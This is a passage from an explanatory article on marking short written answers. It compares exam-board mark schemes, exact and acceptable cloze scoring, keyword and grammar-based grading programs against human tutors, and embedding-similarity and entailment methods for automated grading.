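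| Ignore | The wording neither earns the mark nor costs it | "3D" for the tertiary structure of a protein |
| Insufficient | The answer needs more correct detail to earn the mark | "Enough time to move", as the reason for the 10-minute delay |
| Reject | The wording cancels the mark, even beside a correct answer | "Swan" for "Schwann" |

AQA's instructions define "do not allow", but the comments say "reject" instead. The instructions do not define "accept", presumably because its meaning is obvious. They also use "allow" for alternative terms such as "smooth" or "free" movement.

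The difference between "ignore" and "reject" matters when a student writes more than necessary. A student who writes that "signals, or action potentials, slow down" still gets the mark, because AQA ignores "signals" and accepts "action potentials" for impulses. But "heat or burn the sample" doesn't get the mark for heating, because "burn" is rejected. Cambridge International makes the same distinction with the words IGNORE and NOT. Most quiz software has nothing comparable, so a containment rule with the key "heat" would give the mark to "heat or burn". To follow such a mark scheme, a program needs a list of wordings that earn a mark and a list of wordings that cancel it.

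Cambridge International also has terms that leave more to the marker. "O.w.t.t.e." stands for "or words to that effect" and covers any answer that keeps the scheme's meaning in different words. "O.r.a.", for "or reverse argument", covers answers that state the point in reverse. If the scheme has "the reaction is faster at higher temperatures", a student could write that it is slower at lower ones. These terms cover wordings that nobody predicted, which a list can't do. But markers can disagree about whether an answer is "to that effect", whereas they can hardly disagree about whether "get used to the conditions" appears in AQA's comments.

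AQA reduces the problem by collecting unexpected answers before the main marking starts. Its markers study a number of scripts, discuss answers the scheme does not cover, and agree on a ruling for each. Anyone who finds a new one later must refer it to the Lead Examiner. A late addition can still be unfair to students whose scripts have already been marked. *Do Cloze Tests Work?* (Brown, 2002) describes a simple solution from language testing. Three teachers listed acceptable words before marking began, and a new word could join the list if two of them agreed. They then rechecked every test they had already marked. Rechecking is tedious on paper, but an automated grader can do it in seconds, an advantage that does not depend on understanding language.

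### Does strict marking keep students in the same order?

Some researchers accept that strict marking is harsh but doubt that it does much harm. *Japanese Cloze Tests* traces this view to a 1979 review by Oller, who concluded that strict marking may lower percentage scores but should not change how students rank against each other.

The evidence comes mostly from cloze tests, which are passages with words removed for the student to restore. Wilson Taylor introduced them in 1953 to measure how readable a text was, and language teachers later adopted them as a general test of proficiency. Markers can use exact scoring, which credits only the original word, or acceptable scoring, which credits any word that fits. Researchers can score the same answers both ways, so any difference in the marks comes from the scoring method. But each gap holds only one word, and cloze tests measure language, so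 the results are only a rough guide to how markers treat students' explanations of biology in full sentences.

Exact scoring lowers marks. *A Meta-Analysis of Second Language Cloze Testing Research* (Watanabe and Koyama, 2008) combined results from earlier studies of adults learning English. On tests of 25 to 50 gaps that researchers had scored both ways, the average was 22.3 with acceptable scoring and 14.9 with exact scoring, about a third lower.

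The ranking of students changes much less. Laing (1988), in *Cloze procedure*, tested 92 college students on two passages with 50 gaps each. The exact and acceptable scores had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Laing concluded that exact scoring could replace acceptable scoring "with little loss of information". Other researchers have reported higher correlations, and a 1997 textbook by Owen and colleagues put the usual figure above 0.97.

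A correlation of 0.92 still leaves room for a fair amount of reshuffling. If the two sets of scores jointly follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the share of pairs of students who come out in a different order is

share of pairs that change places = arccos(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For r = 0.92 this is 0.403 / 3.142, or about 13%, so roughly one pair in eight changes places. At 0.97 it is 8%. On Laing's single passages the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.87, which gives 16% to 19%. Fewer gaps leave less opportunity for good and bad luck with the author's words to even out, and a classroom quiz usually has far fewer than 50 questions.

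The correlation between exact and semantically acceptable (SEMAC) scoring also depends on how many words fit each gap. In *SEMAC and Exact Scoring Correlations in Cloze Tests*, a teacher's course assignment, Flynn (2006) tested this with two sets of 26 gaps in passages from the same textbook. Flynn chose gaps that only one or a few words could fill for one set, and gaps with many possible answers for the other. Five classes of Japanese university students and 12 fluent English speakers each took one of the two tests.

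| Gaps | People | Mean, exact scoring | Mean, acceptable scoring | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few words fit | 56 students in three classes | 9.7 to 10.3 | 11.3 to 12.1 | 0.84 to 0.93 |
| Many words fit | 44 students in two classes | 1.1 | 11.1 to 11.2 | 0.46 and 0.77 |
| Few words fit | 4 fluent speakers | 24.0 | 25.5 | Too few people |
| Many words fit | 8 fluent speakers | 7.1 | 25.3 | Too few people |

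Exact scoring gave students about 1 mark out of 26 when many words could fit the gaps. This partly explains the low correlations, since scores that are nearly all 0, 1 or 2 can barely rank a class. The classes were also small, so the precise figures are unreliable, but the pattern is unsurprising and counts against exact matching of short answers. A sentence about asexual reproduction has far more correct wordings than a gap in a dialogue, so exact scores for it would probably resemble those for Flynn's open gaps more than those from the tests behind the figure of 0.97.

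Exact scoring may also make tests less reliable. Watanabe and Koyama compared reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently a test separates stronger students from weaker ones, and found that it averaged 0.74 with acceptable scoring and 0.64 with exact scoring. Differences between the tests could explain some of that gap, but when they compared only tests scored both ways, reliability was still about 0.07 higher with acceptable scoring.

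Acceptable scoring doesn't make a test more reliable when the test is much too hard for the students. Brown's teachers gave five versions of a 30-gap test to 336 students in Japan. The 193 weaker students averaged about 2 marks with exact scoring, and acceptable scoring slightly reduced reliability on all five versions for them. Among the 143 stronger students, it raised reliability on four of the five.

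Brown's results also partly support the objection. Acceptable scoring added about 3.5 marks to the stronger students' average and only 0.5 to the weaker students', so the two groups stayed in the same order and moved further apart. But the penalty for exact scoring depended heavily on which words Brown had removed from the passage, which was the only difference between the versions. Exact scoring lowered the stronger students' average by 2.3 marks on one version and 5.2 on another. The teachers handed the versions out in rotation, so the students taking each one should have been about equally able. Ranking students across versions by their exact scores would have put some lower because of the version they were given.

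### Pass marks, feedback and second-language writers

Even if strict marking ranked test-takers in the same order as lenient marking, many decisions depend on the mark itself. The fluent speakers who took Flynn's open-gap test averaged 27% with exact scoring and 97% with acceptable scoring. If the pass mark were 50%, a fluent speaker with the average score would fail under exact scoring.

An exam board can compensate by lowering the pass mark, but this corrects only the number of students who pass. If half the students pass under each kind of scoring and the correlation is 0.92, the formula for pairs also gives the share of students whose result changes, again about 13%. For every 100 students, about 6 who would have passed with acceptable scoring now fail, and about 6 others pass in their place. A teacher who sets a quiz with a fixed pass mark of 60% may make no adjustment.

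Students also can't learn from rank order which of their answers were right. A false rejection gives them reason to doubt something they had understood, and it can mislead teachers too. On one of Flynn's open gaps, 86% of the students wrote an acceptable word and none wrote the original. A teacher who saw only the exact-word scores would conclude that the whole class needed to go over it again.

Rigid keys are a particular concern for students writing in a second language. Watanabe and Koyama quote a definition from the Association of Language Testers in Europe, under which a test is biased if a feature irrelevant to what it measures disadvantages one group. Requiring the textbook's English in a biology exam would fit that definition. Cambridge International's *Will candidates be penalised if they make a spelling mistake* states that its exams do not assess a candidate's level of English,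 except in English exams. Examiners accept phonetic spellings of scientific terms as long as the word is recognisable and could not be confused with another term. The board advises extra care with "glycogen", a store of sugar in the liver, and "glucagon", the hormone that releases it. Both words can easily belong in the same answer, and a misspelling can leave it unclear which one the student meant.

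Markers do not always follow such a policy. On the Japanese exam for junior doctors, for example, the human markers overlooked a misspelling that should have lost the examinee the point. This kind of inconsistency can help or hurt a student who spells poorly. A program at least treats the same misspelling the same way every time, even if that means always rejecting it.

Brown's students were all second-language learners, and the stronger ones lost more marks to exact scoring. The weaker students lost few because they rarely found any word that fitted. If the same holds in science exams, a rigid key most harms students who know the biology and have enough English to explain it, but not in the examiner's words.

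## Human markers compared with pattern-matching programs

Pattern matching makes an answer key more flexible by replacing its list of accepted wordings with a rule about which words an answer must include and which words make it wrong. Butcher and Jordan (2010), in *A comparison of human and computer marking of short free-text student responses*, tested such programs against six science tutors at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Overall, the programs matched the question author's marks more often than the average tutor did. The answers date from 2007, years before anyone used language models to mark, but few later studies have had as many people and programs mark the same answers.

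### What a pattern rule contains

One of the university's questions asks what students can say about the forces on a snowflake that is falling at a constant speed. The snowflake is neither speeding up nor slowing down, so the air must push it up exactly as hard as gravity pulls it down. An invented rule for this question might work as follows:

1. The answer must contain a word for the upward force, a word for equality and a word for the downward force.
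2. "Upward", "resistance", "drag" and "friction" count as words for the upward force. "Equal", "same" and "balances" count for equality, and "downward", "gravity" and "weight" for the downward force.
3. A word still counts if it has one letter wrong, missing or added, or two neighbouring letters swapped.
4. The words can come in any order, with other words between them.
5. The answer fails if "not" comes just before a word for equality.
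6. The answer also fails if it contains "greater", "stronger" or "more". Developers call this a "do not accept" pattern.

In OpenMark, the university's own quiz software, the author could write the first two steps as a single line, in which a vertical bar means "or" and a space means "and":

`upward|resistance|drag|friction equal|same|balances downward|gravity|weight`

These ten words give 36 combinations, or 216 counting different orders, before allowing for misspellings and extra words. A teacher using exact matching would have to type in every full sentence.

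Suppose three students answer the question. The first writes "Gravity is the same as the air resistence". It contains "gravity", "same" and, with one letter wrong, "resistance", so it earns the mark. The second writes "The upward force is not equal to the downward force". This has all three required words but fails at step 5. The third writes "Air resistance cancels out the weight". This is correct, but the rule rejects it because "cancels" is not among the words for equality.

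If the author adds "cancels", the third student gets the mark, but so does anyone who writes "Air resistance cancels out some of the weight". That answer is wrong, because the snowflake would then still be speeding up. The author therefore needs to check each addition against other answers that might contain the same word.

Tolerance for misspellings also needs limits. OpenMark ignores a wrong or missing letter only in words of at least four letters, presumably because changing one letter of a short word often produces another word. It handles common typing errors well, but less well when the first letter is wrong.

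Word order doesn't matter in the snowflake rule, because if one force equals another, the second also equals the first, but it does matter in "the Earth orbits the Sun". An OpenMark author can require words to appear in a particular order with at most a few other words between them. But a rule that requires "Earth", some form of "orbit" and "Sun" in that order also accepts the incorrect answer "The Earth is orbited by the Sun".

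FreeText Author, a commercial program that the university also used, avoids this by analysing the grammar. *e-Assessment for learning?* (Jordan and Mitchell, 2009) describes its template for the answer "The Earth rotates around the Sun". A matching answer needs a verb such as "rotate", "orbit" or "travel", with "Earth" or "world" as its subject, followed by "around the Sun". The program reduces verbs to their basic form, so "is orbiting" also matches. "The Sun orbits the Earth" does not match, because the Sun is the subject.

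FreeText Author can also distinguish "The forces are not balanced" from "The forces are balanced" without any special rule. Simpler programs handle negatives less well. On a question about recognising rocks, OpenMark could not link the "not" in "if it was not fragmental and by looking for banding" to "fragmental" alone. A correct answer can also contain a negative. In the Oxford project, one student wrote that asexual reproduction "won't be done only at a specific time", meaning it can happen at any time.

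Question writers don't need to know any linguistics to use FreeText Author. They type in model answers and choose the keywords, and the software suggests synonyms and builds the templates. For the snowflake question, the writer entered three acceptable ideas (the forces are balanced, the upward force equals the downward force, there is no resultant force) and between 9 and 13 model answers for each. Writing a question and its patterns took from a few minutes to several hours, and revising the patterns after seeing students' answers sometimes took more than a day.

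### Six tutors and a program on seven science questions

Adults on an introductory science course typed the answers in practice quizzes that did not count towards their grade. Jordan, an experienced course author with no background in programming, developed the patterns using answers from students who had started in October 2006. She then left the patterns unchanged while the program marked answers from the February 2007 intake.

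Six tutors volunteered to mark the same answers. They came from four scientific disciplines and had worked for the university for 2 to 30 years. They received guidelines like those for ordinary assignments and marked each answer right or wrong. Jordan also marked the answers, without seeing anyone else's marks, and her marks served as the standard for comparison.

The table gives the percentage of answers on which each marker agreed with her. Intrusive rocks are igneous rocks that cooled slowly underground, while extrusive rocks cooled quickly at the surface.

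| Question | Answers | Average tutor | Lowest and highest tutor | FreeText Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. What velocity tells you that speed does not | 189 | 98.9% | 97.4% to 100% | 99.5% |
| B. The forces on a falling snowflake | 248 | 91.9% | 83.9% to 97.2% | 97.6% |
| C. How igneous rocks form | 150 | 86.9% | 80.7% to 94.0% | 94.7% |
| D. Telling an intrusive rock from an extrusive one | 129 | 96.7% | 91.5% to 98.4% | 97.6% |
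| E. Why intrusive rocks have larger crystals | 92 | 95.1% | 92.4% to 97.8% | 98.9% |
| F. Recognising a metamorphic rock | 129 | 90.8% | 86.0% to 97.7% | 97.7% |
| G. Recognising a sedimentary rock | 132 | 83.2% | 66.7% to 90.2% | 89.4% |

The program beat the tutors' average on every question. Across all 1,069 answers, agreement was about 97% for the program and 92% for the average tutor. The best tutor on each question did about as well as the program, scoring higher on three questions, lower on three and the same on one.

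Few tutors were that good throughout. Butcher and Jordan ranked the seven markers on each question by their kappa with Jordan, then averaged the ranks. The program's average rank was 1.9 and the best tutor's was 3.0. Three tutors averaged about 4, and the last two averaged 5.0 and 6.1. Gaps of 1.8 or more were statistically significant, so the program was clearly ahead of five tutors but not of the best one. The paper divides the markers into three distinct groups and puts the best tutor in the top group with the program. The 1.8 threshold does not support that division, because the best tutor was only about 1 rank ahead of the next three.

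Agreement among the markers varied widely from question to question. On question A, where the single word "direction" was enough, the tutors and the program gave identical marks to all but 8 of the 189 answers. On question G, which students can answer in many ways, at least one marker differed from the others on 64.4% of the answers.

The paper does not separate false rejections from false acceptances. But on every question, the program's average mark fell between those of the harshest and most lenient tutors, so it was not unusually strict or generous overall.

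### Why the tutors' marks differed

Some of the tutors' marks were plainly wrong. The guidelines for question C described igneous rocks as forming from magma. One tutor rejected answers such as "From molten rock that has cooled and solidified", not knowing that magma is molten rock. The six tutors came from four disciplines, so some were marking outside their own subject. Another error was inconsistent marking, as when one tutor accepted "Through cooling of molten rock" but rejected "When molten rock is cooled".

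Markers also misread answers. In the Open University blog post *Short-answer questions*, Jordan recalls a tutor who read "distance" as "direction", the word that earned the mark on question A. She admits she makes the same sort of mistake "all the time".

Other disagreements were about where to set the standard. Jordan had decided "The forces are equal" was not enough for the snowflake question, presumably because it does not say that the forces act in opposite directions. Three tutors agreed with her and three gave the mark. Two of the lenient tutors thought the answer was partly right and deserved credit. The third gave similar answers full marks in a separate exercise marked out of three, so apparently saw nothing missing. Either decision is reasonable for an introductory course, but the study counts all three lenient tutors as disagreeing with the yardstick.

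Tutors also differed over how much to assume. The answer "They solidify from the molten state" leaves out what solidifies. Some tutors assumed the student meant rock, while others gave no credit.

Experienced examiners disagree for much the same reasons. In Ofqual's study of hard-to-mark responses, Morin and colleagues attributed disagreement on 51 of the 64 biology answers at least partly to uncertainty about what the student meant. Lapses of attention played a part in 23, clear misapplication of the mark scheme in 21, and imprecision in the mark scheme in 15 (some answers had more than one cause). One student comparing a man with diabetes to a healthy man wrote that glycogen levels "would be a lot lower for the healthy man", which is the reverse of the correct answer. Some examiners assumed that the student had left out "than" before "for", which would make the sentence correct. Between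 them, the examiners gave every mark from zero to the maximum.

A program can eliminate slips of attention. Once someone has entered "magma" and "molten rock" as equivalent, it treats them the same way every time. But it cannot determine what a student meant by an unclear answer, and a bad decision about how to mark that answer affects every student who writes it.

### Where the program went wrong

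Many of the program's mistakes came from wordings that Jordan had not anticipated. Before the test, for example, she had never seen a student answer question G by writing that a sedimentary rock "would crumble easily". Such gaps are easy to fill afterwards. By July 2008, after further work on the patterns, agreement on question G had risen from 89.4% to 97.5% on a new batch of answers.

Sentence structure was harder to fix. FreeText Author had particular trouble with "and" and "or". One student named gravity and wind resistance as the forces on a hailstone and added that "they are equal". Butcher and Jordan considered this an exemplary answer but had not found a way to make the program accept it. The program handled most misspellings well, but not those that produced another real word, such as "deceases" for "decreases".

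A "do not accept" pattern can also reject a correct answer. On question D, the program rejected the correct answer "Extrusive rocks have smaller crystals, and intrusive have larger crystals" because it matched a pattern for the wrong answer "Extrusive rocks have larger crystals". The answer would have passed if the student had used a full stop instead of the comma and "and". The invented snowflake rule would also reject an answer that correctly described the forces and added that the snowflake doesn't fall "any more quickly".

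Some false acceptances resulted from deliberate leniency. FreeText Author flags answers that nearly match a model answer, and the university initially gave students the benefit of the doubt. According to Jordan and Mitchell, this made the marking less accurate on two of the seven questions. An answer could have all the right words in the wrong order, such as "gravitational energy is converted to kinetic energy" when the correct answer was the reverse.

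Human markers did better than the program when a student followed a right statement with a wrong one. For question A, one student answered "direction and acceleration". The program found "direction" and gave the mark. Jordan and the tutors all felt that "acceleration" showed the student had not understood. Another student described a "balanced force acting on the hailstone with more downward force", which contradicts itself. An author can add a pattern to exclude any one of these answers but can't anticipate all of them. Jordan and Mitchell found that these answers came from genuine misunderstanding and not, as people often suspect, from students trying to trick the program.

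Human markers are better than a program at noticing contradictions, but they may disagree on how to mark them. Morin and colleagues describe a student who gave two correct features of fungal cells and two incorrect ones. Some examiners ignored the errors and gave two marks, while others deducted one mark. Butcher and Jordan likewise expected several human markers to be inconsistent on answers of this kind.

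### Keyword rules written by a student

In summer 2008 the university hired an undergraduate, who was not studying computer science, to write rules for the same seven questions. The student wrote one set in OpenMark and another as regular expressions, neither of which uses any knowledge of grammar. The student developed the rules using between 129 and 317 answers per question from a later intake, then tested the rules on the February 2007 answers that the tutors had marked.

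OpenMark agreed with Jordan on 87.9% to 99.5% of answers, depending on the question, and the regular expressions on 88.6% to 98.9%. Over all the answers combined, both agreed with Jordan about 95% of the time, slightly less often than FreeText Author and more often than the average tutor. OpenMark trailed FreeText Author most on question F, where its agreement was 88.4% against 97.7% and also fell below the tutors' average.

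The student then improved the rules with more answers and tested them on the full collection, about a third of which was new. OpenMark's marks now matched Jordan's on at least 97.9% of the answers to every question. That figure somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because the student had already seen most of the answers.

Butcher and Jordan call the result "a huge surprise", since a beginner using a simple method had almost equalled a linguistic one. The student wrote all 14 sets of rules in 15 days, including learning both systems. In OpenMark, most took 4 to 15 lines per question. Trying to raise the result for the snowflake question above 98.8% expanded its rule to 40 lines and gained about half a percentage point.

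On questions like these, then, analysing the grammar seems to matter less than having plenty of real answers from which to write the rules.

### How much the result shows

Collecting those real answers and marking them carefully is also the main obstacle for most teachers. Six of the questions needed between 100 and 250 answers before the rules worked well, and the seventh needed considerably more. This work can be worthwhile for a university that reuses its questions with thousands of students, but hardly for a teacher writing a quiz for a class of 30. By 2013 Moodle had a similar type of question, but few academics used it, partly because it required so many marked answers.

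Exam boards have enough students, but they rarely have any answers to a question before the exam takes place. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, notes that high-stakes exams in England almost never use questions that students have tried before. A board would therefore have to write its rules from the first scripts to come in. Answers from practice quizzes may not be a good substitute. Butcher and Jordan found that students wrote longer answers, more often in full sentences, once the quiz counted towards their grade.

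Using Jordan's marks as the standard also favoured the program. She marked blind, but she had built the patterns to reproduce her own decisions, while the tutors had only written guidelines to follow. In effect, the study compared one expert's judgement, applied mechanically, with the judgement of six tutors.

This could make a substantial difference. Suppose 20 of the 248 snowflake answers resembled "The forces are equal". Each of the three tutors who accepted them would lose about 8 percentage points of agreement with Jordan, and the average for all six tutors would fall by 4. The actual gap between the tutors' average and the program's on that question was 5.7 points. Butcher and Jordan also compared the tutors and the program with the tutors' majority view, which would help settle this, but they give those figures only for question A, where there was little disagreement.

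Jordan was often in doubt about her own marks, and after marking a large batch she usually found inconsistencies in them. A stronger test would use an expert who had not worked on the patterns. Such a test would probably narrow the program's lead but not remove it, because rejecting "molten rock" or giving different marks to near-identical answers is an error by any standard.

The marks were also only 0 or 1, which suits a program that looks for one idea at a time. Questions worth several marks are harder to mark this way. In the Oxford project, the program gave the same mark as the examiner on 91% and 96% of answers to the two one-mark questions, but on only 75% of answers to the questions worth three and four marks. Each extra mark is another chance to disagree, so some of this drop would occur with human markers too.

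### How consistently trained examiners mark

The Open University's tutors followed written guidelines, but the study did not give them the joint practice and continuous checks that exam boards use. Examiners in England mark on screen, and senior examiners have typically already given a definitive mark to about one in 20 of the answers. The examiners don't know which answers these are, so the boards can see how often an examiner reaches the definitive mark.

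Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, analysed millions of these checks. In physics, where most questions are worth six marks or fewer, examiners made 2.19 million of them in 2015. They gave the definitive mark in 94.7% of cases, a lower mark in 2.7% and a higher one in 2.6%. In 0.6% of cases, they were out by more than one mark. Physics examiners were about as likely to be too generous as too harsh, whereas exact matching errs mainly by rejecting correct answers.

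Agreement fell as the number of marks for a question rose, so it was probably higher than 94.7% on one-mark answers. The type of mark scheme also matters. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* cites earlier research in which examiners agreed more on questions with tightly fixed answers than on those where they had to identify creditworthy points themselves. The second kind requires examiners to recognise every acceptable variation, and paraphrase makes this harder.

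Still, the boards' own checks probably make marking look better than it is, because senior examiners rarely include ambiguous answers in them. Holmes, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *Marking consistency studies*, avoided this problem by having up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts for each of 23 exam papers. They compared each examiner's total for a script with the principal examiner's. The differences had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 4% of the available marks on biology papers for 16-year-olds, about 2% in mathematics, and 9% to 14% in English literature at the same level.

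Where the researchers could compare the two sources, the spread was about a third wider than in the boards' data. This may be partly because the examiners took less care, since no student's grade was at stake. But the researchers also left out anyone whose marking the principal examiner rated as problematic, which makes the results look better. Seniority helped only slightly. Team leaders' totals differed from the principal examiner's by 6.6% of the marks on average, and ordinary examiners' by 7.4%.

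All this research judges markers against a senior examiner's mark, so it counts some legitimate differences of opinion as disagreement, though probably fewer in physics than in English. In their 2018 update to *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira found little change in marking consistency between 2013 and 2017. Ofqual still relies on this research and told Parliament in 2025 that marking is "generally good across the system".

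The physics examiners' 94.7% falls between the Open University tutors' 92% and FreeText Author's 97%, but the questions, answers and number of marks all differed, so these figures cannot show whether FreeText Author would have beaten trained examiners. Its lead over the tutors also does not show that other programs outperform human markers. In the biology study by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, the second expert did better than the programs.

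## Scoring answers by closeness in meaning

Similarity scoring compares each student's answer with a reference answer, so it doesn't need pattern rules or lists of wordings. However, an answer can be close to the reference in topic or wording and still be wrong.

### From a sentence to a score

An embedding model is a language model that converts a text into a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Developers train it on many paired texts, adjusting it until texts that belong together have similar vectors. "Regulates" and "controls" occur in similar contexts, so two sentences that differ only in that word have nearly the same vectors.

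The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one vector by its counterpart in the other and adds the results. |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

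This example uses invented three-number vectors. The reference answer about the cell membrane, "controls what enters and leaves the cell", has the vector (5, 5, 1), and the student's answer, "it regulates which substances pass in and out", has (5, 2, 1). Their dot product is 25 + 10 + 1 = 36. Their lengths, √51 and √30, multiply to 39.1, so the cosine similarity is 36 / 39.1 = 0.92. The student's answer scored 0.13 on token-level F1.

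Another student writes "does not control what enters and leaves the cell". The first two numbers stand for the topic and the third for whether the sentence affirms or denies, so the vector is (5, 5, −1). The similarity is (25 + 25 − 1) / 51 = 0.96, so the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. Real embeddings do not separate meaning this neatly, but they mostly encode a sentence's topic, which the word "not" leaves unchanged.

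### Why reversals score high and paraphrases score low

Real models make this mistake too. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version of itself and with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for closeness in meaning to the original. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negated version the higher similarity score, and the ninth gave both the same score.

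That pair is unusually bad. Across a large collection of sentence pairs, Cao found that when people had rated two sentences 0.8 or higher, the paraphrase outscored the negation about 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, the negation scored higher slightly more than half the time. Student answers that deserve some credit probably often fall in that second band, since few students reproduce everything in a reference answer.

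In a long sentence, a negation can have almost no effect on the similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example about research grants in which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 between the two sentences. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

Cao finds the positions in the vectors that best separate paraphrases from negations and gives them more weight. In the invented example, multiplying the third number of every vector by five gives the paraphrase a score of 0.94 and the negation 0.33. The method substantially improved how real models handled negation. Cao would still use the ordinary vectors for tasks that depend on topic, but marking depends on both topic and negation.

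Some changes in meaning are even harder to detect than negation. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check meant to detect when software had changed an instruction's meaning by rewriting it. The check missed all 56 harmful rewrites. Similarity scores were worst at detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should". They were somewhat better at detecting negations, but still no better than guessing. One rewrite replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Many wrong answers in science exams contain similar reversals, such as the claim that extrusive rocks have larger crystals than intrusive ones.

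People change only a word or two to reverse a sentence's meaning, but most of the words to restate it faithfully. In Frias' material, a typical reversal and its original had about 72% of their combined vocabulary in common, compared with about 6% for a faithful restatement. Cosine similarity follows wording closely enough for this difference to make it a misleading measure of meaning.

Some embedding models do capture the difference in meaning, though. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, and the two best models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time.

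A fixed threshold makes poor use of that ability. In the median case, the best threshold for answers that shared many words with the original differed by 0.26 from the best threshold for answers that shared few. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building software on language models, includes an answer checker that by default accepts anything scoring at least 0.8. When Frias ran it with nine model configurations, it accepted between 43% and 85% of the wrong answers, and accepted correct answers only 3 to 18 percentage points more often. The test sets were small and built to include many wrong answers that resembled the right ones, so the rates would be different for a class of students. Students who misunderstand a topic often write something quite unlike the reference answer, which a similarity score is more likely to catch.

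Teachers can't reuse a cut-off that was set for a different model. When people considered two sentences almost unrelated, most models in Cao's tests scored their similarity between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family of models scored it between 0.6 and 1. A cut-off of 0.8 would be strict with most models but would accept some unrelated answers with that family.

A correct answer can also score low because it uses symbols. A physics student may write "E_total = const." where the reference answer has a sentence about the conservation of energy. *Evaluating NLP Embedding Models for Handling Science-Specific Symbolic Expressions in Student Texts* (2025) reports that embedding models handle text that mixes words and symbols poorly, even though the symbols may express the entire meaning of the answer.

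### Setting the scale with fifteen marked answers

If the right threshold varies by question and model, a teacher can mark a few answers and use those marks to set it. Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues tested this in *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, using a widely used collection of 2,273 answers to 80 questions from an introductory computer science course in Texas. Two instructors had marked every answer from 0 to 5. Across the whole collection, similarity to the reference answer was only a weak guide to the mark, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.54 depending on the embedding model. The relationship also varied widely between questions.

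The researchers therefore fitted a separate curve for each question:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between each student's answer and the reference.
2. Choose 15 answers spread evenly from the least similar to the most similar, and mark them by hand.
3. For each remaining answer, take a weighted average of the 15 marks, giving more weight to answers with a similar score.

The weight is exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the difference between the two similarity scores. The constant σ controls how quickly the weight falls as d increases, and the best value with 15 marked answers was 0.046. For example, suppose the teacher has marked only three answers, with similarities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and given them marks of 2, 4 and 5. For a new answer with a similarity of 0.72, their weights are 0.03, 0.91 and 0.22, and the predicted mark is 4.1.

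With 15 marked answers per question, the predictions had a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.717 marks out of 5. RMSE resembles mean absolute error but squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so large mistakes count for more. The two instructors' marks differed by an RMSE of 0.659, so the program's error was not much larger than the difference between the instructors. Simpler methods based on counting words had produced errors of 0.887 and 0.999, and a method in which generative AI wrote extra versions of the reference answer had produced an error of 0.779.

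Desmarais and colleagues also report that their method had a lower error than several models that other researchers had trained specifically for marking, the best of which had an RMSE of 0.732. The lead was only 0.015 marks, and their method did worse on correlation, with 0.55 to 0.62 against 0.78 and 0.90 for two of the trained models. They dismiss correlation because it becomes erratic when nearly every student gets full marks, as happened on some questions. That is a fair objection, but those questions also make the RMSE misleadingly low, since a program that always predicts 5 has a tiny error on them.

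Marking 23 answers per question by hand reduced the error further, to about 0.60, but each question had only around 30 answers, so few were left for testing. In a class of 30, marking 15 answers by hand saves at most half the work, so the method makes more sense for a course with hundreds of students.

The program uses the 15 marks to estimate how strict the teacher is and what range of similarity scores to expect, but the marks can't correct errors in those scores. If a correct paraphrase and a reversed answer both have a similarity score of 0.72, both get a mark of 4.1, however carefully the teacher marked the other 15 answers.

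### Entailment and its direction

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Such a model looks better suited to marking than cosine similarity, because it has a category for answers that are on topic but wrong.

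*Marking* (2024) uses the reference answer as the premise and the student's answer as the hypothesis. It treats the parts of the student's answer that follow from the reference as correct, those that contradict it as incorrect, and those that do neither as irrelevant. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) also uses an entailment model with the reference answer as the premise and the student's answer as the hypothesis.

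The order of the two sentences doesn't affect their cosine similarity, since cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a), but it does affect the result of an entailment test. The reference answer here is again "The membrane controls what enters and leaves the cell".

| Student's answer | Does it follow from the reference? | Does the reference follow from it? |
|---|---|---|
| "It regulates what goes into and out of the cell" | Yes | Yes |
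| "It controls what enters the cell" | Yes | No |
| "It controls what enters and leaves the cell, using proteins as channels" | No | Yes |
| "It has no control over what enters or leaves the cell" | No, it contradicts it | No, it contradicts it |

If the reference is the premise, the second student passes despite leaving out half the answer, and so would a student who wrote only "The cell has a membrane". The third student's answer adds correct information that the reference lacks, so it gets a neutral result, which *Marking* would treat as irrelevant material.

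Reversing the test, so that it checks whether the reference follows from the student's answer, fixes both cases but creates another problem. A student who writes that the membrane "controls what enters and leaves the cell and produces its energy" passes because the reference follows from the first half of the sentence. The second half is false, but nothing in the reference shows that.

A developer can run the test both ways. If each text follows from the other, the answer deserves the mark. If only the reference follows from the answer, a person or system that knows biology still has to check what the student added. Omissions also need a separate check. *Marking* flags content in the reference that the student left out, and *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* splits the reference into segments and measures how many the answer covers.

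### Correct answers that a model classes as contradictions

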